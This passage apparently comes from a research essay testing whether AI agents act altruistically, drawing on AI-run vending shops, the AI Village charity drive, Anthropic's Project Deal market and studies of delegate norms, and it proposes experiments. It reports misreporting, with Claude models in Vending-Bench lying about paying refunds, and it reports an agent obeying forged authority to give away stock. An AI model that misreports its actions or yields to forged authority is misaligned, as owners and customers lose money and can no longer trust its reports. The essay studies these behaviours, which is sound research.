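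The model's behavior as a Soviet vending machine fits the simulated-character explanation well. Its response to the invented rule and forged minutes suggests that it obeys anyone who seems to have authority. There is less support for altruism, since nothing suggested that the journalists needed free snacks.

Later agents are harder to manipulate. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says that within six months the shop was doing so well that it became "a bit boring". In a trial with about 25 Fortune journalists, another agent refused requests for firearms and marijuana and wasn't fooled by a forged letter. But refusing to buy a gun is weak evidence that an agent would refuse to give discounts, and the original shop's agent had refused harmful requests too.

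Some newer models have gone to the opposite extreme in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year, handles refund demands and is scored on its final balance. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that three Claude models lied about paying refunds and that a later one, Opus 4.8, did not. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, reached a record average balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

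In less than a year and a half, one company's models went from giving away stock to withholding refunds they owed. The withheld refunds make it harder to see the earlier giveaways as a sign of a stable trait in Claude models generally. They don't prove indifference to real people, because the customers were simulated and a model told to maximize its balance may just have been following instructions.

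### Raising money for charity

Charity work might seem a better place to look for altruism. In 2025, AI Digest gave four agents in its public experiment, the AI Village, their own computers and a shared chat. Their assignment, which is also the title of AI Digest's page on the project, was *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that in 30 days they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium.

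The organisers chose the goal and the donors paid, so the total does not show that the agents had a motive to give or sacrificed anything. The agents did pick the charities, but both appear regularly on published lists of effective charities, so the agents could have simply recalled them.

Visitors to the chat got one agent to make computer games, another to watch cat videos and a third to tutor them in mathematics in Spanish. These requests took time away from raising money for people who never appeared in the chat. A model that weighed everyone's interests would have had a strong reason to keep fundraising, so the interruptions fit better with an assistant's habit of helping whoever is typing. The evidence is mixed, because the agents also wasted a lot of time writing documents and progress trackers that nobody had asked for.

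More capable agents repeated the fundraiser in 2026 and raised only $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes this mainly to a smaller human audience, partly because people could no longer join the chat. The amount raised therefore depended more on the audience than on the agents' concern for anyone. Tekofsky describes the Village as a field experiment that can't cleanly isolate causes.

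### A cheap bicycle

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, with no human intervention once trading began. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran three other versions to compare its models. The larger Opus 4.5 sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one version, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

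Haiku had in effect given the buyer $27 of the seller's money. This was probably poor bargaining rather than generosity, since Haiku is the weaker model. But prices alone can't show which it was, because a generous agent and a poor bargainer would both sell for too little and pay too much.

The employees didn't notice who was losing out. They rated the deals' fairness on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. An owner's satisfaction is therefore not a reliable measure of how much an agent has given away.

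### Who pays, who asks, and whether anyone asks

These records cover long periods, real goods and situations with no standard textbook answer. They rarely distinguish between the explanations because the person who asks for the gift also tends to receive it, while an owner outside the conversation bears the loss. An experiment could assign these roles separately.

To vary who pays, the researcher could fund some gifts from the shop's budget and others from an allowance that the agent may spend on itself. Project Deal included something like this allowance when one employee let her agent buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. An agent that gives freely from the shop's budget but keeps its own allowance is careless with the owner's money rather than generous.

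A researcher could have the customer, the owner or an unrelated colleague request the same $10 discount for the same customer. An obedient agent should grant it more readily when the owner asks, while an agreeable one should go along with whoever is in the conversation. If the agent cares about the customer, its decision should depend more on how badly the customer needs the money than on who asks.

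In the most useful condition, nobody asks the agent to give. Suppose the stock list shows a crate of milk that expires tonight, and a delivery note mentions that the hostel next door has run out. An agent that only grants requests will let the milk spoil. The researcher could then raise the cost to the owner by making the milk saleable, to see how the agent weighs that cost against the hostel's need. As in the scanner task, the researcher should check separately that the agent can find both facts and work out what the gift would cost.

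### What people expect of a delegate

An agent that cares about everyone involved still has to decide how generous to be with its owner's money. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* measured what people consider appropriate, using Krupka and Weber's rating method. In one experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate each way of dividing £10 would be in a dictator game. Half read about a person who made the decision themselves, and the other half about a person who had delegated it to a language model. In the other experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game.

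The table shows how the average ratings changed, on a scale from −1 to 1, when a model made the decision instead of a person.

| Other player's share, out of 10 | Making this split as dictator | Rejecting this ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 |

Raters still considered an even split the most appropriate choice for either kind of dictator. But they judged the model more harshly for every gift from nothing to £7, while the differences from £8 upwards were not statistically significant. In the ultimatum game, rejecting a low offer was no more acceptable to them when a model had made it. Rejecting an offer of more than half was more acceptable when it came from a model, apparently because such an offer is unfair to the person the model represents.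 The paper concludes that people want a model acting for them to be neither ungenerous nor too generous.

Only the ultimatum game supports the "too generous" part. In the dictator game, nearly twice as many people thought giving away the full £10 was the most appropriate choice for a model as thought so for a person. The even split lost almost as much approval as the £4 gift, which suggests raters partly disliked the delegation itself. The study had no version in which a person delegates to another person, so the results may reflect what people expect of any delegate.

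### Two sets of norms, two predictions

A model that copies the norms for people should give the same amount whether it plays for itself or for someone else, whereas one that follows the norms for delegates should change its behaviour when it acts for someone, in a direction that differs between games. Comparing the two conditions can therefore help show which norms a model follows, unless it always gives half, which is acceptable under both sets of norms.

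Models that usually give much less, such as Qwen 2.5 7B, or much more, such as Mistral 7B, are better candidates. Each model would play both games, sometimes for itself and sometimes for a named person who has left the decision to it. The prompt shouldn't tell the model to maximize anything.

| What guides the model | Dictator game, acting for someone | Ultimatum game, acting for someone |
|---|---|---|
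| Norms for people | Same gift as for itself | Same offer as for itself |
| Norms for delegates | Low gifts rise; very high gifts can stay | Offers above half fall |
| The owner's financial interest | Gives nothing | Offers as little as the other player will accept |
| Equal concern for the owner and the recipient | Moves towards half from either side | Moves towards half from either side |

The last row assumes that the two people are equally well off. It differs from the delegate norms in the case of a model that gives nearly everything away when it plays for itself. Once a real owner bears the cost, concern for that owner should make the model give less, even in the dictator game, where raters did not particularly object to a model's largest gifts.

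Llama 3.3 70B offered less when it advised a person than when it played for itself. This best fits the owner's-interest row, because the offers fell well below half. However, the adviser prompt may also have changed how the model interpreted its task.

The test would need many runs because the differences between the two sets of norms are small. With the weights that Krupka and Weber estimated for people, the new ratings raise the appeal of giving everything rather than half by only about 76 cents in a $10 game. The test should also include a version in which the model portrays a human assistant deciding for an employer. If the model behaves the same way there, it is following a norm for delegates in general. Either way, it can't simply be copying the dictators in published experiments, who could keep whatever they didn't give away. It could still be portraying a conscientious employee, though.
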